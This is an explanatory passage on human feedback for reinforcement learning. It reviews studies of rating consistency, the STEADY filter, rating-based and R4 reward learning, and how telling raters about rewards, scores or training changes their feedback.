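Yu and colleagues tested how consistently people use a rating scale. They recruited 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate videos of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half clicked "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The researchers left out negative numbers because everyday scales often have none and because negative numbers would have encouraged people to separate good clips from bad ones.

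Each participant rated 200 three-second clips, each showing a single movement. The second hundred clips repeated the first hundred in the same order. The researchers did not tell participants about the repetition, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice it. The table shows how often people gave a clip the same rating both times. The last column gives the calculated rate for random choices, with every answer equally likely.

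| What counts as the same rating | Participants | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same binary answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| Same score from 0 to 10 | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scores no more than 1 point apart | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scores no more than 2 points apart | 77.7% | 40% |

People repeated an exact score far less often than they repeated a binary answer. When scores within 2 points of each other counted as a match, the groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.775). But this tolerance makes agreement much easier, especially for people who use only part of the scale. Someone who chose at random between 5 and 9 would land within 2 points of their earlier score 76% of the time, almost as often as the real participants did. Binary agreement can also be high by chance. Someone who pressed "good" at random 80% of the time would repeat their answer 68% of the time. Yu and colleagues did not correct for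 chance, so we can't tell from these percentages which kind of feedback was more reliable.

People's standards also drifted. The average rating moved by more than 5% of the scale between the two halves for 41 of the 45 people who gave scores and 33 of the 45 who gave binary answers. About two-thirds of these shifts were upward. Improvement by the robot can't explain the drift, because people rated the same clips in both halves. A simple contrast with the previous clip can't explain it either, since almost every clip came after the same clip both times.

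Differences between people were larger still. On average, a participant's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the scalar group, compared with 58% in the binary group. Part of this gap may arise because a finer scale makes differences easier to detect. Even so, a designer who pools raw scores from many people will be combining scores from people who use the scale differently.

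Yu and colleagues then compared the feedback with what three kinds of algorithm try to learn from it: Q-values for TAMER, the ranking of actions for policy shaping, and advantages for COACH. They found no significant difference between binary and scalar feedback in any of the three comparisons. This gives no support to the common view that scalar ratings are too noisy to use, though it doesn't prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally informative. Both groups needed just under half an hour, so scalar ratings didn't take noticeably longer to give.

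### STEADY

Yu and colleagues developed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to make better use of scores. It estimates the boundary between approval and disapproval from each person's ratings, instead of assuming that the boundary is at 5.

1. **Start two groups.** STEADY puts each of the first 20 ratings in a positive group if it is above average and in a negative group otherwise.
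2. **Place each new rating.** It tries the rating in both groups and keeps it where it leaves the groups further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other group.
3. **Calculate a weight.** The weight depends on where the rating falls within its group.
4. **Adjust the groups.** If the rating is within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY usually moves the lowest positive rating to the negative group and the highest negative rating to the positive group.
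5. **Produce the human reward.** This is the weight, with a plus sign for the positive group and a minus sign for the negative one.

Suppose a generous rater's groups are 5, 6, 7 and 8, 9, 10, and the rater gives another 6. Adding it to the lower group leaves the groups' averages 3 points apart, while adding it to the upper group would leave them 2.25 points apart. STEADY therefore counts the 6 as negative. For a strict rater whose groups are 0, 1, 2 and 4, 5, 6, it would count a 6 as positive.

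The weight depends on two shares of the group. A is the share that lies between the averages of the two groups, and B is the share between the group's own average and the new rating. The formulas are

weight = 1 + A + B, if the rating is on the side of its group's average away from the other group

weight = 1 − A + B, if it is on the side nearer the other group

For example, if the positive ratings are spread evenly from 6 to 10 and the negative ones from 0 to 4, a 9 has a weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 and a 7 has a weight of 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. But a 6 has a weight of 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it counts as stronger praise than a 7. The second formula may contain a misprint, because Yu and colleagues intend the weight to reflect how strong the feedback is.

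They tested STEADY by training a separate TAMER agent on each participant's ratings and running each agent ten times on the real robot. They measured performance by environment reward, with possible returns from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY averaged 4.22 points more than agents trained on binary feedback, 5.12 more than agents trained on scores with 5 subtracted, and 4.99 more than agents trained on scores that the software had converted to "good" if above 5 and "bad" otherwise.

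The comparison with scores minus 5 is the fairest, because both sets of agents learned from the same people's ratings, while the binary feedback came from a different group. The results imply that, without STEADY, agents trained on the scores did about 0.9 points worse than agents trained on binary feedback, so the finer scale did not help by itself.

STEADY's largest lead, 6.07 points, was over a method that compared each score with the average of the last 20. The clips followed the robot through whole attempts, so during a run of good movements this method would mark a decent one as bad. This may explain its poor result and is a reason to be careful about subtracting a recent average.

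None of the agents trained on ratings used the environment reward, so the experiment does not show whether STEADY would help when a designer combines the two signals. The experiment also used recordings of a robot that failed half of its attempts, so people had many failures to disapprove of. Because STEADY always keeps a negative group, it would treat some of a rater's approval as punishment even if the rater liked everything a pretrained agent did.

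### Fitting a model to rating levels

STEADY sorts all scores into two groups. Rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues developed, keeps each level of the scale separate. It fits a human-reward model by finding step-by-step rewards that would explain the level the rater gave each clip.

The model predicts a return for every rated clip, and the algorithm rescales these returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted return and sets boundaries that put as many clips in each level as the rater did. For example, if a rater called two clips "bad", five "okay" and three "good", the boundaries fall between the second and third clips and between the seventh and eighth. The boundaries therefore depend on how strict the rater is.

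If G is a clip's rescaled return, and Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of level i, the predicted probability that the rater chooses that level is

Q(i) = exp(−k(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁)) / (sum of the same expression over all levels)

The product of the two brackets is negative only when G lies between a level's boundaries, so the level containing G gets the highest probability. The setting k determines how sharply a level's probability falls when G is outside its boundaries. With five equally wide levels and k = 30, a clip with G = 0.5 has a 62% chance of getting the middle rating, 19% for each neighbouring level and 0.5% for each extreme.

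The loss for each clip is −ln Q(i), where i is the level the rater chose. In this example, the loss is 0.48 if the rater chose the middle level, 1.68 for a neighbouring level and 5.28 for an extreme one. The algorithm adjusts the predicted rewards to reduce the total loss, so large disagreements have much more influence than small ones. It then trains the agent on the predicted rewards, without environment rewards.

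### Ratings against pairwise choices

White and colleagues compared their method with learning from pairwise comparisons in a study of 20 people. Each participant trained a simulated robot, which was either a runner, a swimmer, or a one-legged hopper that had to learn a backflip. They spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes choosing between pairs, in random order.

People gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. However, each comparison involved two clips, so participants judged more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute. They found rating less demanding and less discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

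For the runner and the swimmer, agents trained on ratings did at least as well as those trained on comparisons. White and colleagues report a consistent advantage for ratings among the three most successful participants on each task, but they selected these participants after seeing the results. For the backflip, they judged the best agents from videos and preferred the one trained on ratings.

Participants could only rate a clip as good or bad, so the study provides no evidence about fine scales. A binary rating carries no more information than a choice between two clips. Any advantage of ratings over choices must therefore have come from the speed of rating, from judging clips separately, or from the learning algorithm.

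### How many levels to offer

White and colleagues tested finer scales, with one of the researchers as the rater. They trained the simulated runner three times on each scale from two to eight levels. Scales with three to seven levels gave better results than those with two or eight. They suggest that people can easily attach a meaning to each level when there are few but struggle when there are many. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single expert who knew the purpose of the test.

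The number of rating levels affected the results even with simulated raters, which apply the levels consistently. In White and colleagues' simulations, more levels helped a two-legged walking robot but harmed a four-legged one. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) used the same tasks but found that more levels helped the four-legged robot. With k = 1, it earned an average of 478 with six levels and 149 with two. Both studies used 2,000 simulated ratings for this robot, so the effect of adding levels seems to depend on the algorithm's other settings.

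One of those settings is the rater's strictness. For the runner, Rose and colleagues changed how much environment reward a clip needed to reach each level. The strictness that worked best with two levels was not the one that worked best with six. They also tried a formula for Q(i) that uses only the distance between G and the middle of each level:

Q(i) is proportional to exp(−k(G − Mᵢ)²), where Mᵢ = (Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁)/2

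The original formula equals this one multiplied by exp(kw²/4), where w is the width of the level. The two formulas therefore agree when all the levels are equally wide. Otherwise, the new formula makes narrow levels more likely than the original does. Rose and colleagues found the new formula less sensitive to strictness. After they changed the formula and tuned several ordinary neural-network settings, the walking robot's results varied less with the number of levels. They describe the work as unfinished, and no people took part in the experiments.

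Levels become unequal partly because raters use some much more than others. An untrained agent gets mostly "bad" ratings, so a small batch of training data may contain only those. The algorithm then has no basis for placing the boundaries between levels, and the model may learn to predict "bad" for everything. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by including every level in each batch and giving rare levels more weight. It also changed the loss so that mistaken ratings did less damage. Each change improved performance.

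Luu and colleagues tested rating scales with two, three and four levels on two robot tasks, using Gemini, an AI model that can interpret images, as the rater. Four levels gave worse results on both tasks. Two worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the outcome is clear, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which the robot can do partway. These results suggest matching the number of levels to the distinctions a rater can see, but people may see different distinctions than an AI model does.

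### R4: letting raters choose their own levels

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (January 2026) introduced R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), which needs no boundaries between rating levels. R4 repeatedly draws one clip from each level, predicts the clips' returns, and ranks the clips by predicted return, starting from 0. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its level.

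Suppose the algorithm draws three clips from levels 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks their returns 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67

The model has put the first and third clips in the wrong order, so the algorithm adjusts the model's predicted rewards. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so the algorithm couldn't use them to work out which way to make small adjustments. R4 therefore uses an approximation of the ranks that changes smoothly.

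The earlier method pulls the predicted returns of all the clips in a level towards the middle of that level. R4 lets returns within a level differ, as long as every clip in a higher level has a higher return than every clip in a lower one. This makes sense because a rater may call two clips "good" and still think one is better.

Eight people tested R4, seven of them with a background in AI or computing. They rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping forward, or both. Each person chose how many levels to use and could add a new level if a clip fell outside the range. People used between 4 and 12 levels and spread the clips unevenly across them, with only one clip in some levels.

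The researchers trained agents on 100 ratings per person for each task, using both R4 and the earlier rating-based method. The reaching agents had an average return of −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with the earlier method. The hopping agents averaged 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the earlier method. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants rated their workload low, at 2.05 out of 7, although the first three did not fill in the questionnaire.

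Because both methods learned from the same ratings, this is good evidence that R4 performs better than the other method when people design their own scales. No group used a fixed scale, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-designed scales work better than a fixed one. The raters also had more expertise than most users would.

In simulations, the number of rating levels made little difference to R4 but a large difference to the earlier method. R4 also tolerated far more random error. In a balancing task, moving 80% of the ratings up or down by one level harmed R4 about as much as moving 10% harmed the earlier method. The researchers show mathematically that R4 should still learn the right order if better clips get higher ratings on average.

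Rating levels with few clips could be a weakness of R4. It draws a clip from every level each time, so if a level contains only one clip, that clip appears in every draw. A single mistaken rating could then have a large influence, which a bounded scale is supposed to prevent.

R4 also trained the agents in these tests without environment reward. Its loss depends only on the order of the returns, so doubling every predicted reward would not change the order or, ideally, the loss. A designer would therefore have to put the predicted rewards and an environment reward on a common scale before adding them, as Nayak and colleagues did for their off-road robot.

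## Experiments on what raters are told

Designers decide how much to tell raters before the rating begins. Zhang and colleagues told GUIDE's raters only to assess how well the agent was doing, while Bignold and colleagues explained the best strategy for Mountain Car to everyone in advance. A designer can disclose or withhold four things about the rewards and the learning.

| What raters can learn | How it might sound in the corridor | What they might do with it |
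|---|---|---|
| How the program calculates the environment reward | "The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 at the goal." | Copy the formula, or notice what it leaves out |
| How the software converts and weights a rating | "A 5 is neutral, and ratings count half as much as points." | Use the scale as intended, or exaggerate to reach a certain total |
| The agent's current score | "The agent has −3 points so far." | Judge the score instead of the behaviour |
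| That the agent learns from the ratings | "Your ratings will change what the agent does." | Rate to teach, not just to describe |

A designer can make each of these choices separately. Raters can know the rules of Pong without seeing the score, as in most of the contrast-effect trials, or see the score rise without knowing what earns points. They also need to know the goal, but the designer can explain it without giving the reward formula. In the corridor task, for instance, "Reach the last square quickly" is enough.

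### Reasons to withhold the calculation

Ratings add something to an environment reward only if they contain information that it lacks. A rater who knows the formula may simply apply it. If w is the weight on the ratings, the agent then receives

r_env + w·r_env = (1 + w)r_env

With a positive w, this multiplies every return by the same number, so the best policy doesn't change. In the corridor, with w = 0.5 and no discounting, the straight walk from square 1 earns 9 instead of 6, and the walk with one bump earns 7.5 instead of 5. The ratings only make the rewards larger. They can do harm if the conversion adds a constant to each rating, as a uniformly generous or harsh rater would.

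A rater who also knows the weight can steer the total. Suppose the rater thinks a step should earn T points overall. The human reward that achieves this is

r_human = (T − r_env) / w

The sum is then T whatever the environment reward was, so the rater has cancelled the environment reward. In the boat race, suppose hitting a target earns 1 point, w is 2, and the rater thinks the move deserves nothing. A human reward of −0.5 brings the total to 0.

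That would help with the boat, but the rating is right for only one weight. If the designer later reduces w to 1, the same −0.5 leaves a net reward of half a point for every target, so the boat again gains by collecting them. A human-reward model fitted to such ratings would have the same problem. A bounded scale limits how far raters can steer the agent this way, because human rewards between −1 and +1 can change the total by at most w.

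Raters who know the formula don't have to use it in either of these ways. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) describes a highly effective way to train a TAMER agent by rating every action according to the environment reward that would follow if the agent acted perfectly from then on. These ratings require knowledge of the formula but add a lot to it. In square 2 of the corridor, a step in either direction earns −1, so copying that reward would be useless. Ratings that look ahead would be 7 for stepping right and 5 for stepping left.

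### Reasons to explain it

Raters who don't know what the agent is rewarded for may guess wrongly. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) asked nine people to think aloud while they watched videos of an agent learning to cross a grid of ice and holes. One inference was that the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. In a larger study of 34 people, the researchers explained the reward structure first, so that study can't show what people assume without an explanation. Nobody gave ratings in either study, so it is unclear how much such guesses would change a score.

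The guess about safety could do harm if the environment reward is correct, because raters who mark down risky routes could teach the agent to be needlessly slow. If the programmer forgot to include safety in the reward, those raters add it through their scores, and teaching them the formula might have persuaded them to ignore safety. Withholding the formula therefore makes more sense when the designer suspects that it is incomplete.

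Informed consent may also require a fuller explanation. Someone might be happy to rate a game-playing agent but object to training a commercial product, and can't make that choice without knowing what the ratings are for. Not every rater necessarily needs the formula, though. A designer could say that a programmed score also guides the agent, ask for people's own judgement, and explain the calculation after the session. But a product that collects ratings indefinitely may have no natural point at which to explain it.

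The evidence on withholding the calculation from raters is indirect, because none of the experiments below randomly assigned some raters to learn it and others not to.

### Showing people the numbers behind their choices

The closest test is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026), though its participants compared pairs of clips instead of rating them. The clips showed a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. The researchers first taught every participant the reward function, including the penalty for moving and the reward for reaching the destination.

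The Bradley-Terry model usually assumes that people compare the sums of the rewards in the two clips. Another assumption is that they prefer the clip with less regret, which is the total value the agent lost by not taking the best action at each step:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V* and Q* are the values of states and actions if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. Suppose two clips of the corridor both start in square 2. In one, the agent steps right twice. In the other, it steps left and then right, returning to square 2. Both clips earn −2, so the first assumption predicts an even split. But the step left had a Q* of 5 when the best available was 7, so that clip has a regret of 2 and the other has none. With regret in place of summed rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the two steps right 88% of the time.

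Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit one assumption or the other more closely. The table compares each attempt with a control group that saw only the clips and a neutral question.

| What the researchers changed | Aiming for sums | Aiming for regret | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's sum or regret | Closer (p < 0.01) | Closer (p < 0.01) | 39–43 |
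| Taught people to calculate it | Closer (p < 0.01) | Closer (p < 0.01) | 10 |
| Taught it on one task, then tested another | Closer (p < 0.01) | No clear change | 10 |
| Reworded the question | Slightly closer (p < 0.05) | No significant change | 9 |

The displayed numbers influenced people even though the researchers did not tell them to use the numbers. This supports the worry that people who see the environment reward for each clip may reproduce it in their judgements.

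The control groups had also learned the reward function, but their choices tended to fit regret better than summed reward. In the experiment with two tasks, the control group's choices fitted regret more closely than the trained group's choices fitted summed reward. People in the control groups seem to have considered whether the vehicle was making good decisions, rather than just adding up the rewards they saw. Since everyone knew the reward function, the experiment can't show whether people who didn't know it would have chosen differently.

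Getting people to choose more as the algorithm assumes usually helped it learn a better reward function. In the one exception, the researchers taught people to compare sums and tested them on the same task. People's choices fitted the assumption better, but the learned reward functions were worse. The researchers attribute this to the fact that comparing sums can leave several reward functions equally plausible. In the corridor example, people who faithfully compared sums would have no preference between the two clips, so their answers would not show which way the agent should go.

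The results of the smaller experiments are less certain than their p-values suggest. The tests compared individual choices, up to 50 from each person, so a few people with strong habits could strongly affect them. Calculating regret seems to have been tiring. In the experiment with two tasks, people who had learned to calculate it reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards.

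The same approach could help with ratings. Telling people that the software treats 5 as neutral might keep them from scoring as if they were giving school marks. It would not reveal how heavily their ratings are weighted, which a rater would need to know to steer the total. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this.

### Explaining how the environment works

Two people who know the same formula can still disagree about an action if they expect different consequences. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), Shaheen, West and Zhang tested how such expectations affect feedback. Their 211 participants, mostly university students, helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into a hole.

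The researchers randomly assigned people to be told either that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, or that the ground was extremely slippery, with tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone was given the same goal. Nobody saw the elf walk, so participants could not check the description against what happened.

They then gave three kinds of feedback, none of them ratings. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to replan. The researchers measured whether the resulting routes were closer to the best ones for slippery ground or for stable ground.

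People who read the danger description thought a slip near the edge was more likely and favoured more cautious routes. Their feedback shifted by about one standard deviation in total, whether they had seen pictures of dry grass or ice. This pattern did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback.

| Pictures people saw | Rise in expected risk of slipping (standard deviations) | Shift in feedback explained by that rise | Remaining shift |
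|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.33 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Ice | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Part of the remaining shift may come from people doing what they thought the researchers wanted, or from beliefs that the single question about slipping didn't capture. The researchers could randomly assign descriptions but not beliefs, so the split between the two columns is less certain than the total.

The researchers' model of the game shows why the belief matters so much. The penalty for a fall is 100 points, and on slippery ground a player on a tile next to a hole has a one-in-three chance of slipping into it. The expected loss from stepping onto that tile is therefore about 33 points on slippery ground and zero on stable ground. The formula includes the penalty for a fall but not its probability.

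Raters who wrongly believe a shortcut is unsafe would mark it down, and the agent could learn to avoid it. But a designer can explain how the ground behaves without revealing the reward formula.

In ordinary training, raters watch what happens and may correct their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues warn that this won't always happen, because a cautious rater may stop the agent from ever trying the action that would prove them wrong. The study's descriptions were also far more extreme than most everyday misunderstandings, so smaller differences in belief may have smaller effects.

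### Displaying the agent's score or uncertainty

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues gave some raters information about the agent while they trained it. Fifty-one people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris online, as often as they liked for seven days. One group saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, another saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move, and a control group saw neither. People could press a feedback key repeatedly to give a stronger rating.

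| Display | Extra training time | Extra key presses | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | +220% | +165% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | +128% | +390% | 645.1 |

Both displays kept people involved longer, though the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction. The differences in final performance between each display group and the control group could easily be due to chance (p = 0.267 for the performance display and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty display).

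The uncertainty group gave the most feedback and had the worst agents on average. Li and colleagues suggest that people tried to improve whichever number they saw, and they cite the management saying "you get what you measure". The formula for the uncertainty chart makes this plausible. The software compared the current board with the three most similar boards on which the agent had already received feedback, and calculated

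U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to those boards, starting with the nearest. If the distances are 10, 12 and 14, U is 11.2. When the rater presses a key, the current board joins the set at a distance of 0, so the three distances become 0, 10 and 12, and U falls to 4.8. Praise and punishment lower it equally, whether or not they are right. Someone who wanted to shrink the bar only had to press something.

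People in the uncertainty group also gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle. The researchers thought feedback on those boards would not help the agent learn. People who saw the performance display trained over many more moves but pressed keys less often per move. They may have been more selective, or their agents may have needed less correction.

Knox and colleagues also found that more feedback doesn't guarantee a better agent. They programmed some Tetris agents to choose worse moves when the rater's feedback became less frequent. Among people who trained their agents successfully, these agents seemed to receive more feedback, although the difference was not significant. Across all participants, they learned to play less well than ordinary TAMER agents (p = 0.015).

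The performance display may be less useful when an agent also receives environment reward. Li and colleagues' agents learned only from ratings, so a rater who watched the score could pass on information the agent didn't have. If the agent already learns from the score, ratings based on it partly repeat information it already has. Displaying the score could still keep people involved, while making their ratings less independent.

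### Telling people that the agent is learning

A rater who knows that the agent is learning might stop giving feedback once the agent seems good enough. Knox and colleagues thought this could harm the agent, in which case the best results might require deceiving people about their role. But they also considered that people who knew they were teaching might pay closer attention.

In one experiment, 57 students gave feedback from −4 to +4 on an agent playing Tetris. The researchers told 27 students that the agent would learn from their feedback, and asked the other 30 to critique what they said was a recording of a learning agent. The agent actually learned from both groups. The researchers saved each agent's policy after every 80 moves, up to 720, and tested each saved policy over 20 games.

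The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. Because a small study can miss a real difference, the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no difference" by 4.67 to 1 for the frequency of feedback and 4.28 to 1 for performance. If a difference and no difference were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of no difference would be a little over 80% for each measure.

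This is moderate support for being honest with raters, and Knox and colleagues add that deceiving people to improve an agent would be ethically questionable. A small effect remains possible, because the default setting they used for the alternative hypothesis gives large effects a lot of weight. The main tests covered the amount of feedback and the final result, not the scores people gave to particular moves, so those scores could have changed without much effect on how TAMER performed.

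Knox and colleagues found that both groups gave more praise than punishment, including the people who thought they were judging a recording. Thomaz and colleagues had suggested that people give more praise because they want to encourage the learner, but this can't be the whole explanation.

The wording of the instructions may have mattered more than the role. In their next experiment, Knox and colleagues told people to reward or punish the agent if they felt it was necessary, instead of whenever it made a good or bad move. Those who trained an agent nearly identical to the one in the previous experiment gave less feedback than people had given there. People weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments, so other differences could have contributed.

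### Bargaining with an AI in training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that people who were told their decisions in the Ultimatum Game would train an AI to make proposals behaved differently from people who were not told this. In the game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so a player who receives an unfair offer has to choose between money and fairness.

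People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even though each rejection cost them money. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account by the researchers' university, WashU, reports this result across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6.

The effect did not depend on people expecting better offers later from an AI they had taught to be fair. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool told some people that only another participant would meet the AI, and told others that nobody in the study would. Both groups still rejected unfair offers more often than the control group, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research.

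The researchers did not ask people for their reasons, and Kool cautions that participants may not have been thinking about the future. Knowing about the training may have only strengthened their usual dislike of unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), a follow-up, supports this reading. Some participants were told they were training an AI to respond to proposals, including ones they might make themselves in a later session. They could have earned more by teaching it to accept low offers, but they rejected unfair ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign of intuition rather than calculation.

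This evidence about raters is indirect, because participants made decisions about their own money and did not score an agent. Disclosure may have mattered here and not in Tetris because everyone who rates a Tetris agent wants it to clear lines, so a rater's own values have little effect on the ratings. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice may have strong views about how it should behave, and may express them more forcefully after learning that the ratings will shape it.

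The change also lasted when Treiman and colleagues invited people back and told them that their decisions would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to behave as if they still were. If raters react in the same way, a designer would need separate groups to measure the effect of disclosure, because people who were first told that their ratings count would keep rating as if they did, even after being told otherwise.
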